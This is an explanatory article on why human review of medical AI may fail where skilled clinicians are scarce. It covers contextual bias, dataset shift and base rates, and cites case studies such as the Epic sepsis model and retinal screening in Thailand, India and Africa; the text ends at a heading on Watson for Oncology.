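# Human Oversight of Medical AI Where Skilled Clinicians Are Scarce: Contextual Bias and the Missing Reviewer

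## What is a human in the loop in medicine, and why does it matter who that human is?

Medical AI is software that finds patterns in the records or images of past patients and applies them to a new patient, usually to suggest a diagnosis or a treatment. It makes mistakes, and the standard safeguard is a clinician who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. The clinician needs skill and time to do this, but much of the hope for medical AI is that it will help in places where very few people have either.

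W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, explained the phrase "human in the loop" in an interview with Michigan Law by comparing two cases. In the first, a patient photographs a lesion on one arm, an AI system analyses the photograph and reports that the lesion is precancerous, and the patient receives that report as the diagnosis. In the second, the system flags the lesion as possibly precancerous, and a dermatologist, who is the human in the loop, looks and agrees before the patient hears anything.

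A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an individual decision that an algorithm also informs. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use a version of this definition that covers only people involved in the particular decision, which excludes the engineers who built the system and the hospital committee that bought it. Their definition sets no standard of competence. Other writers count only "meaningful" oversight, which leaves out anyone who merely rubber-stamps the algorithm's output. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include such people because laws regularly put people into automated decisions without making sure that they can do anything useful there.

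Clinical decision support is software that gives a health worker advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the worker. In autonomous use, people act on the system's output without a clinician reviewing that case. *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (Price, 2019) gives the example of IDx-DR, an autonomous diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed onto the market in 2018. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. A worker in an ordinary primary care practice photographs the eye with a largely automated camera, and the software reports whether the patient has more-than-mild disease. If so, the patient should seek further care; if not, the patient should come back in a year. No ophthalmologist sees the image. The worker could in principle refuse to pass the result on, but nobody expects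 them to assess the retina themselves.

### What the person is there to do

People who call for a human in the loop often don't say what the human should do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, several of which come up often in medicine.

The human reviewer's most obvious job is to correct errors. If the software classifies a harmless mole as precancerous, someone has to recognize that it is harmless. That person needs to know enough about skin lesions to judge the cases the software gets wrong, which may be the hard ones.

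Fitting the advice to the patient is a different task. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood is available for transfusion. The estimate may be good for most patients but useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or in a clinic that has no blood. Catching this depends more on knowing the patient and the clinic than on specialist training. The reviewer also needs to know the assumptions built into the software, which a risk score alone doesn't show. Noticing that a system performs worse for some groups of patients than for others is even harder for anyone who sees patients one at a time.

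Another job for the human in the loop is to explain the result kindly. In the Michigan Law interview, Price rightly treats this as separate from double-checking, since someone who is excellent at reading skin images may be poor at delivering bad news. Legal scholars writing for Bar-Ilan University argue that rules about medical AI tend to treat the patient as an independent holder of rights who needs notice and transparency, when patients are often anxious, confused or impaired and depend on somebody else's judgement. Time, a shared language and some trust help such patients.

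A person may also be in the loop to carry responsibility. With decision support, the physician keeps the final say and therefore the moral and legal responsibility. Crootof and colleagues consider this fair when the physician has the power, information, judgement and time to make the decision. When one of these is missing, the physician becomes what other scholars have called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result they could not have changed. The person's other roles are to take over when the system breaks down, slow it to a safer pace, turn a patient's vague complaint into terms the software accepts, or keep a post that automation would otherwise abolish.

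Price (2024) points out in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* that these jobs can also conflict. A designer wants the physician to make the whole system more accurate, while a patient wants the physician to put that patient's case first, even if average accuracy suffers. Physicians may resist deferring to software because their standing and employment depend on being in charge. Requiring only "a clinician" does not resolve these conflicts.

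### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues attribute the vagueness of the rules to a habit of thought they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". Machines are fast, consistent and tireless at repetitive work, while people are better at judging context. So when an algorithm turns out to be bad at context, the natural remedy is to add a person, and policymakers expect to get the strengths of both. Adding a person is also politically attractive because it gives regulators an identifiable target.

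A human and a machine working together are not simply the sum of their parts, because putting a person next to a machine changes what the person does, often for the worse. Somebody who used to make the decision now has to watch a machine make it, and people are known to be bad at watching for long periods. The handover between them also creates new opportunities for error. In the starkest example from Crootof and colleagues, Tesla's driver-assistance software switched itself off less than one second before impact in sixteen known instances, leaving a human in control too late to do anything useful.

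Adding a person can still help. The same article describes a Michigan state system that accused people of benefit fraud with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers appear to have helped a good deal. Their involvement still did not make the accusations reliable, so it is not enough to know that a human reviews a system's decisions.

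Combining physicians with a model can also give disappointing results. Price describes work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato, who gave physicians different amounts of explanation for a model's recommendations. Physicians who received a little accurate information did worse than the model alone. Those who received a lot of accurate information did better than those who received a little, and those who received a lot of partly accurate information did worse. These results would be hard to predict from the separate strengths of doctors and computers.

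The trap is a claim about how policymakers reason. Crootof and colleagues support it with examples but do not measure how often adding a person fails. The three disagree about much else, which lends the claim some weight. In a footnote, Crootof describes Price's view of medical AI as "techno-utopian", and Price describes the other two as holding a "progress-hating monster" perspective. All three agree that lawmakers should decide what the person is for, and then regulate the person and the machine as one system.

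### Price's argument about places without experts

The problem is more serious where reviewers are scarce, which was the subject of Price's 2019 article. The article starts from the most attractive promise of medical AI, that it could spread expertise to people who now go without. Price writes that "an algorithm is easier to copy than an oncologist". Training a specialist takes years and a great deal of money, while software is comparatively cheap to duplicate.

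Developers mostly build these systems with data from high-resource settings, which have ample specialists, equipment and drugs. They have sensible reasons for this. Collecting good data takes computers and staff, and as late as 2008 only about a tenth of US hospitals had electronic health records. A famous hospital's name also reassures buyers, and probably regulators and insurers. But the resulting data come from a narrow range of hospitals. When Price wrote, more than 500 medical AI studies had used a single public dataset of patients from one Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston, while academic medical centres made up about 2 per cent of American hospitals.

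But the promise is for low-resource settings, which lack those specialists, equipment and drugs. They also have different patients and can offer different treatments. Price expects systematic errors when a system built in one kind of setting is used in the other, and calls this contextual bias. It differs from the better-known kind of algorithmic bias, in which software learns a prejudice already present in its data. Contextual bias would arise even if the original hospital's care and records were excellent and free of prejudice.

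Price gives four reasons to doubt that a human in the loop, the safeguard most people propose, will catch such errors. Reviewers may not know the right answer themselves. They may follow the software even when other information shows it is wrong, which is automation bias. After years of relying on it, they may lose the skill to judge for themselves, which is deskilling. The last reason, and for Price the strongest, is what he calls provider absence: nobody present may have the skill to recognise and correct the error. A safeguard that requires an expert fails in places without one, which are the places the software was supposed to help. Price told Michigan Law that "you just lost the value of the tool" if an eye-screening tool works only when an ophthalmologist double-checks its answers.

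Price considers the objection that all medicine has this problem, since doctors also train in rich teaching hospitals, go to work in poorer ones, and adapt. Price has two main replies. A reference book lets a doctor see that the preferred treatment assumes equipment the clinic lacks, whereas opaque software gives a recommendation without reasons. And a learning system cannot correct itself with use if the clinic has no means of sending data back to the developer. The reply about missing data has held up better than the one about opacity, because a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and answers questions in ordinary language, will readily supply reasons. Whether the person reading those reasons can tell good ones from bad still depends on who that person is.

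How much it matters who the reviewer is depends heavily on how much expertise it takes to catch a mistake. Spotting a wrong diagnosis does not always seem to require the skill to make the right one. If it did, a clinic without a specialist would have no safeguard at all. A nurse who could never have named a disease may still see that a child is much sicker than the AI's assessment indicates, and send the child to hospital. Only trials in real clinics can show how often this happens.

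In a 2019 article, Price presented contextual bias as a prediction, writing, "I cannot yet point to instances where such problems have happened". Price accepted that careful developers and regulators might prevent these problems altogether, and also warned against comparing imperfect software with ideal care when the alternative for many patients is poor care or none.

His later work is more critical of the reviewer's role. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) cites a growing body of research showing that clinicians are badly prepared for the governance work they are given. The Regulatory Review's summary of that article, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), adds that small and underfunded hospitals often cannot afford to test AI systems themselves, so their clinicians have to do that too. Abulibdeh (2026) goes further in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint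 written with colleagues for *The Lancet*, and argues that human review works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. The Viewpoint is an opinion piece, and it concerns reviewers who are on site.

### Who is actually in the room

Price observes that accounts of medical AI typically picture the human in the loop as a well-trained physician with adequate time and resources. That picture is hard to sustain in Africa, which has 2.6 doctors per 10,000 people, compared with about 39 per 10,000 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The African figure comes from 2022 World Health Organization (WHO) data reported in Intelpoint's *Only 7 African nations meet the WHO's recommended doctor-to-population ratio*. It includes comparatively well-staffed Tunisia, Algeria and Libya, so the average south of the Sahara is probably lower.

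National averages overstate how many doctors rural areas have because health workers cluster in cities, according to a data note in Our World in Data's *Physicians (per 1,000 people)* (2026). They also hide the shortage of specialists, who are most likely to catch an error in their own field. Price cites a 2016 count of 298 doctors for Liberia's 4.5 million people. Six were ophthalmologists, or one for every 750,000 people. In rural India, one doctor could be responsible for as many as 30,000 people.

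Rich countries have a milder version of the same gap. The usual rough estimate is that a fifth of Americans live in rural areas but only a tenth of physicians practise there, so rural Americans have half as many doctors per head as the country as a whole. That is still several times the African average, but a patient with a skin lesion in a small American town may have no dermatologist within a reasonable drive.

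Where doctors are scarce, other health workers treat many of the patients. Across the 47 countries of WHO's African region, doctors made up about 9 per cent of health workers in 2018 and 2019, nurses and midwives 37 per cent, and community health workers 14 per cent. Mid-level health workers, such as Kenya's clinical officers and Nigeria's community health extension workers, do much of the everyday diagnosing and prescribing. They have shorter training than physicians and often see patients alone. They may know the family, speak its language and know which drugs the clinic ran out of last week, so they may be better placed than a distant specialist to fit advice to the patient and explain it. But they may be less able than the specialist to correct a subtle misreading of a scan.

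Some of the missing reviewers in Africa have already qualified and are looking for work. Ghana News Agency's *Africa’s Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026) reports that the region had 23.7 health workers per 10,000 people in 2024, up from 22.8 in 2018, although density fell in 16 countries over the last two of those years. Fifteen countries together lost nearly 200,000 nurses and 3,500 doctors in two years, largely to retirement and migration. The region has only 46 per cent of the health workers it needs, according to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership, yet an estimated 943,000 trained health workers were unemployed in 2024. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) attributes much of the problem to failures to employ, distribute and retain staff.

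## How do different patients and equipment make a model's diagnoses wrong?

Price observes that whether someone has a bleed on the brain does not depend on whether they go to Massachusetts General Hospital or a rural Nigerian clinic. (The best treatment does depend on what the clinic can provide.) But the software's chance of making the right diagnosis may differ greatly between the two, because they have different patients and scanners, and their staff write notes differently.

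Dataset shift is the general term for any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

### What can change between two clinics

Let x be everything the software receives about a patient, such as the pixels of an X-ray or a list of blood results, and let y be whether the patient has the disease. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is the disease rate, and P(y | x) is the chance of disease given a particular input. Training gives the model an estimate of P(y | x).

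When only the mix of patients changes, P(x) is different but P(y | x) stays the same, so a given input still implies the same probability of each diagnosis. But the model's estimate of that probability is likely to be poor for any kind of patient who was rare in the training data, and such patients may be the majority in the new clinic. For instance, the image collections that developers use to train melanoma software largely lack pictures of darker skin.

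Price's clearest case of such a gap comes from genetics and involves no AI. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy thickens the wall of the heart and can kill young athletes who never had a symptom, so doctors use genetic tests to find people at risk. The early data behind those tests included too few black Americans. As a result, many black patients were told they were in danger because of a mutation that does not raise their risk.

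The drug clopidogrel, which helps prevent heart attacks and strokes, has a similar history. A gene variant that makes it less effective occurs in 10 to 20 per cent of people of European ancestry and in 40 to 77 per cent of Pacific Islanders. But 95 per cent of the participants in the initial studies were of European descent, so the drug looked more widely effective than it is. The state of Hawaii sued the manufacturers. Software trained on either body of data would probably repeat the error.

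Hospital records can have the same gaps. In 2009, white New Yorkers were three times as likely as black New Yorkers to be patients at one of the city's academic medical centres, even after researchers adjusted for insurance, age and sex. Boston's academic centres did not show this pattern, so a model's weaknesses may depend on which academic centre supplied its data.

The link between signs and disease can also change, so the same measurements can point to a different diagnosis. Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and doctors check for it using a fairly standard set of measurements. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares departments within a single hospital. It found a statistically significant association with sepsis for 95.1 per cent of the clinical variables in the emergency department,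 but only 37.7 per cent in intensive care. Part of that gap may be due to smaller patient numbers, which make an association harder to detect. Still, white cell count, a common clue, did not separate septic patients from the rest in some departments, and lactate was the only variable that did so in all nine. If the meaning of a blood result can differ between departments in one hospital, it can presumably differ between countries.

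The software works only from an image or a note, and these also vary with who made them and what equipment they used. Price cites software from Washington state that searched medical records for lung cancer patients likely to respond to targeted therapy. It did well in Washington but badly in Kentucky, partly because Kentucky's records used different language.

LLMs handle varied wording much better than older software, but it can still lead them to make mistakes. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots that identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy in the lab did worse than a Google search when volunteers asked the questions, because of how the volunteers phrased them. A hurried clinic note that mixes two languages may differ even more from the wording tested in the lab.

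The disease rate, P(y), can also change even when P(x | y), the way the disease looks in people who have it, stays the same.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose two clinics each use the same test on 1,000 people. The test correctly flags 90 per cent of sick people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy people (its specificity). The disease affects 20 per cent of patients at one clinic and 2 per cent at the other.

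| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | about 16% |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |

The test is equally good in both clinics. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), but those odds start at 1 to 4 in the first clinic and 1 to 49 in the second. A developer who tested the software only in the first clinic could truthfully report that most of its alarms are correct, while a nurse in the second would find that five out of six are wrong.

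A hospital with specialists can review the 116 alarms and discard most of the false ones. A clinic without a specialist has three worse options. It can refer all 116 people, 98 of whom would travel unnecessarily. It can raise the score at which the software sounds the alarm, as tuberculosis screening programmes sometimes do with X-ray software, but it will then miss more sick people. The best option, if the clinic has a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, is to use it on all 116. That test would confirm about 16 of the 18 true cases and clear about 88 of the 98 false ones, so roughly 62 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Running the same software on the same photograph again would not help, because it would normally make the same mistake.

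If the software's sensitivity is still 90 per cent at the clinic, only two of the 884 people it clears at 2 per cent prevalence have the disease, so a nurse could be fairly confident in a negative result. But its sensitivity may be lower there. Price notes that the sickest patients may choose the best hospitals, and a model trained mostly on severe disease could well miss the mild cases that make up much of a rural clinic's work.

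Referral is also a weaker remedy than it seems, because patients may not go. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tried to trace 64 people whom a community health centre in Punjab had referred after an AI eye screening. They reached 28 by telephone. Nine had acted on the advice, but five of those had gone to a facility with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. The true number who went may be higher, since the researchers could not reach everyone. Still, a false alarm here means someone loses a day's work, and repeated false alarms could lead villagers to ignore correct referrals.

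### The hospital in the X-ray

A model can also learn the disease rate of its training hospitals and use it as a clue. The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images.

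The researchers trained an image-recognition model on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

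Zech and colleagues suspected that the model was partly recognising hospitals. They found that a similar model could identify the hospital from the image alone, with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy for Mount Sinai and NIH. Details such as the marker for the left or right side of the body helped it do so. The hospital was also a very good predictor of the diagnosis, since a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have the disease than every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861.

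The researchers then tested this explanation with an experiment. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent. When the two hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the model's score rose at the two hospitals but not in Indiana.

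The Regulatory Review, summarising Price's later work, overstates the problem when it says that what is apparently this model "failed at other hospitals". When Zech and colleagues scored the joint model on each training hospital separately, it got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance inside either one. Its score of 0.931 on the two hospitals combined was misleading, because much of it came from telling them apart. Models trained at one hospital did lose accuracy at the other (from 0.802 to 0.717 in one direction and from 0.750 to 0.695 in the other), yet showed no clear loss in Indiana. But the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a modest decline. The main lesson for a buyer is that a score from pooled hospitals can overstate how well a model will perform at any single clinic.

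### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The pneumonia model was a research exercise, but the Epic Sepsis Model was in daily use. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

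*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic, the model's developer, had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The model raised alarms in 18 per cent of all hospital stays and still missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. The alarms could have helped only 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis, those whom the model flagged and clinicians had not treated in time.

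Part of the drop came from how Epic had defined sepsis rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on a different definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the accuracy of another model, trained locally, also varied substantially with the definition its researchers applied.

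The problem Singh describes is worse for clinics without experts than it was for Michigan. The original model also used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, so it will seem accurate when a skilled clinician has already become suspicious and ordered the drug. Clinics where nobody has the training to become suspicious most need the model's warning, but there the model loses this clue.

Later tests confirmed that the model performs poorly and unevenly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the original model, with differences between hospitals far larger than chance would explain. AUCs in individual tests have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

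Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version. It performed better than the old version at every site, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

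The improved model's alarms are still mostly false. When Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. MetroHealth, a safety-net system in Cleveland, had the highest AUC of the four sites, at 0.92, but only 20 per cent of its flagged patients had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, at 0.85, yet 26 per cent of its flagged patients had sepsis, because the condition was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth.

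The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan had to set its alarm threshold at a score of 14, and Emory, in Georgia, at 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

Wong and colleagues found that the model performed worse at the two sites that were purely academic referral centres than at the two that included community or safety-net hospitals. They suggest that referral centres have more complicated patients and more sepsis that starts in hospital, which is harder to predict. These results do not fit the simplest version of Price's prediction, in which software works best at elite hospitals. Patients at hospitals with fewer resources are evidently not always harder to diagnose.

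But all four systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so this study does not show how it would perform without tuning. A clinic with paper records could not do that tuning. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, and at Michigan this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases from the test. Many rural clinics cannot get a blood count within the hour, or at all.

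### Poor light and slow internet

The Thai clinics where Google tested its software for diabetic retinopathy had no specialists, and many had no dark room. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for diagnosis, which could take ten weeks. Google's software could detect the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

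For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. They found a problem with image quality that no accuracy figure had captured. Google had trained the software on high-quality images and set it to reject any that were too poor to read safely. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

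The software mostly failed to give a result, which is safer than giving a wrong one but still caused problems for patients and staff. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing pictures. The software also had to send each image over the internet for analysis, and one nurse described a morning when people had been waiting since six and the clinic got through ten of them in two hours.

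Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the rules during the study. Eye specialists began to review unreadable images together with the patient's records, so that only patients who needed a referral got one. This was sensible, but it depended on the specialists whom the software was supposed to make unnecessary. The tool also helped nurses, who could act on a positive result at once. Beede told MIT Technology Review about one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

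Rejected images have remained a problem. By 2025 Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 images. The software had rejected 20.9 per cent of them for retinopathy grading, about the same share as in Thailand, while ophthalmologists rejected 13.1 per cent. Patients over 60 were about twice as likely as younger ones to have an unreadable image. Unusable images are a problem in richer countries too. In Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*.

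Duggal and colleagues set up dark rooms with sealed windows at the public clinics in their study, and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes to widen their pupils. The pictures were good, but the commercial software they installed in Punjab had the opposite fault to Google's. It accepted 99.5 per cent of eyes as readable. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable; 21 of those had cataracts, and the software accepted all 21. In a clinic without an eye specialist, a patient would get a confident result from a picture of a cloudy lens, which is worse than an irritating refusal.

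### How well retinal software travels

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy has performed well outside the lab when the image is readable. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software had a sensitivity of 91.4 per cent and a specificity of 95.4 per cent for sight-threatening disease. The retina specialists who checked each image as a safety measure were equally specific but had a lower sensitivity, 84.8 per cent.

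In the Indian sample, Brant and colleagues measured 97.0 per cent sensitivity and 96.4 per cent specificity for severe disease. The software graded four severe cases too mildly but still referred all four. Only 3.7 per cent of the sample had severe disease, so, by the same arithmetic as in the two clinics, only about half of the patients the software graded as severe actually had it.

The Indian figures deserve some caution. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and they kept only images on which three ophthalmologists could agree, which removed some of the hardest. More importantly, the software's training data included images from Indian hospitals, so the study did not really test a foreign model. It does show that a developer who collects local images can get good results at scale. HIT Consultant (2024) reported that Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and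 Thailand.

A cleaner test of whether a model works in a new population comes from Zambia. In *Artificial intelligence using deep learning to screen for referable and vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*, Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained a system on 76,370 retinal images from Singapore and tested it on 4,504 images from 1,574 Zambians who had attended a mobile screening unit. The system had an AUC of 0.973. It detected 92.25 per cent of the eyes that needed a referral and 99.42 per cent of those in danger of losing sight, and it correctly cleared 89.04 per cent of the eyes that did not need a referral. These results support Price's 2019 guess that retinal images might look much the same in any population, and that contextual bias might therefore matter little for them, unlike for images of skin.

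The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four commercial systems on the same photographs of 689 people in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. One was SELENA+, which Nova Hub's *Population-Based Eye Screening Study Published in The Lancet* identifies as the system tested in Zambia. Its sensitivity was almost the same as in Zambia, at 91.8 per cent, but its specificity was lower, at 72.9 per cent. In Tanzania it wrongly flagged about 27 of every 100 people who needed no referral, compared with about 11 of every 100 healthy eyes in Zambia.

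Part of this probably comes from the way results were counted, since the Tanzanian figures appear to count people, and either eye can set off a false alarm. The graders, and perhaps the software version, also differed. Still, all four products had specificities between 70 and 79 per cent. They rarely missed the most dangerous cases. Three found all 93 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and SELENA+ missed one. For a district with few eye doctors, needless referrals would be a bigger worry than missing these cases.

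Other retinal models have performed badly on images from a different region. Mwavu, Kaggwa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Generalisability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, trained several models on a Latin American image collection, where the best reached an AUC of 0.989. On African images, the models' AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.61, which is close to guessing. One model was still 88 per cent accurate, presumably because most of the images showed no disease that needed a referral, and a model can be right about those by calling nearly everyone healthy. The accuracy figure alone might therefore have misled a buyer.

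Mwavu and colleagues blame both the different population and the different imaging, but their study design cannot separate the two. Differences in African retinas are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a Singaporean system did well in Zambia. The variety of the training images and how closely the cameras match seem like better explanations.

Even products sold for the same task can perform very differently on the same patients. Duggal and colleagues tested three on 250 people in north India, where human graders found retinopathy in 27 per cent of the readable eyes. One product flagged 89 per cent of all eyes and had a specificity of 14 per cent. The best of the three had a specificity of 96 per cent but caught only 68 per cent of the eyes with disease. The researchers also dropped an FDA-approved system partway through because it raised too many false alarms.

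Clinics often have little information when they choose an AI system. The Tanzanian researchers started with 26 systems and ended with four, partly because several developers declined to take part or never replied. The Regulatory Review notes that fewer than 5 per cent of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with any information on the race of the patients in their data.

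## Why can advice that is right in one hospital be wrong in another?

Software that diagnosed every patient correctly could still give bad advice about treatment, because how well a treatment works depends on the surgeon, the equipment and whether anyone can look after the patient if something goes wrong. Price considers this a second source of contextual bias, which would remain even if two hospitals had identical patients.

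Sometimes the mismatch is obvious, as when the software recommends radiotherapy in a hospital that has no machine, or a drug that must stay cold in a clinic that refrigerated transport doesn't reach. Such mismatches are probably common in cancer care. According to *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer Treatment* (2025), poorer countries have severe shortages of radiotherapy equipment, and patients there often cannot get or afford essential cancer drugs. Price argues that advice that can't be followed is unhelpful but fairly harmless, because it is easy to ignore.

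Advice is more dangerous when a clinic can follow it, but not safely, than when the clinic can't follow it at all. The drug may be in stock, or the patient may already be on the operating table, and nothing in the recommendation shows that it was meant for a better-equipped hospital.

### A decision in the middle of an operation

Price's fullest example comes from Clare French, a general surgeon. Inflammation of the gallbladder is common, and surgeons treat it with a low-risk keyhole operation to remove the organ. Gallbladder cancer is extremely rare and aggressive, and once it has spread, its prognosis is among the worst of any cancer. But it can look like ordinary inflammation until the surgeon is operating.

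The surgeon first has to notice the gallbladder cancer. Surgeons commonly drain an inflamed gallbladder before removing it, but if it is cancerous, opening it would spill the cancer throughout the abdomen and soon kill the patient. Software that helped surgeons recognise the cancer could be valuable in any hospital.

The surgeon then has to decide whether to continue. Removing the cancer and some of the tissue around it takes more skill, more specialised instruments and a good understanding of the liver's blood vessels and ducts. If it goes well, the patient has had the right operation straight away and may be cured, but if it goes badly, the surgeon can seriously injure the liver, or tear the gallbladder and spread the cancer. The surgeon can instead stop and send the patient to a better-equipped hospital, which brings no immediate benefit but has almost no risk apart from the delay.

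A highly trained surgeon with the right instruments may well be right to continue an operation, while a surgeon without them should often stop. Software trained only on data from leading hospitals would mostly have learned from the outcomes of experts who continued, so it could easily recommend continuing to a surgeon who can't do so safely.

Human surgeons make the same mistake. Price acknowledges that some in community hospitals attempt the bigger operation despite the risk. But they at least know how often they have done it before, while the software has that information only if somebody has recorded it.

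### How the ranking of two treatments can flip

Price also gives an example from chemotherapy. A powerful mix of drugs may make sense at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, because its trained oncology nurses can spot dangerous side effects and step in. In a community hospital without such nurses, a milder treatment may be better.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a strong regimen cures 60 per cent of the patients who survive its side effects, and a mild one cures 45 per cent.

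| Invented example | Strong regimen | Mild regimen |
|---|---|---|
| Cure rate among patients who survive the side effects | 60% | 45% |
| Deaths from side effects, with specialist nurses | 2% | 1% |
| **Overall cure rate, with specialist nurses** | **59%** | **45%** |
| Deaths from side effects, without them | 30% | 1% |
| **Overall cure rate, without them** | **42%** | **45%** |

The overall cure rate is the share of patients who survive the side effects multiplied by the cure rate among those survivors. For the strong regimen this is 0.98 × 0.60, or 59 per cent, with the nurses and 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 per cent, without them. The mild regimen cures about 45 per cent either way. So the strong regimen is better in the hospital with the nurses and slightly worse in the one without them, although the patients have the same cancer and both hospitals diagnosed it correctly.

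Only a very large difference in care would reverse the ranking here. The strong regimen stays ahead until its side effects kill about 26 per cent of patients, and if they killed 20 per cent, it would still cure 48 per cent of all patients. But if it cured only 50 per cent of survivors, the ranking would reverse once side effects killed about 11 per cent. To choose between the regimens, the doctor or the software therefore needs a rough estimate of how many more patients will die without specialist nurses, as well as the fact that the hospital has none.

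The chance of a cure is P(cure | x, a, r), where x is the patient, a is the treatment and r is the staff and equipment available. In the records of a single cancer centre r hardly varies, so software cannot learn its effect from them. The software estimates how well each treatment works at that centre and applies that estimate everywhere. More records from the same centre would make the estimate more precise, but no more suitable for a rural hospital. This is a form of dataset shift that can occur even when the patients are the same.

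The rural hospital may not find out, either. It would have to follow more than 4,000 patients on each regimen to reliably tell a cure rate of 42 per cent from one of 45 per cent. Doctors would be more likely to notice the deaths from side effects, but a patient who goes home with an infection and dies there may appear in the records only as someone who stopped coming.

### What happened with Watson for Oncology

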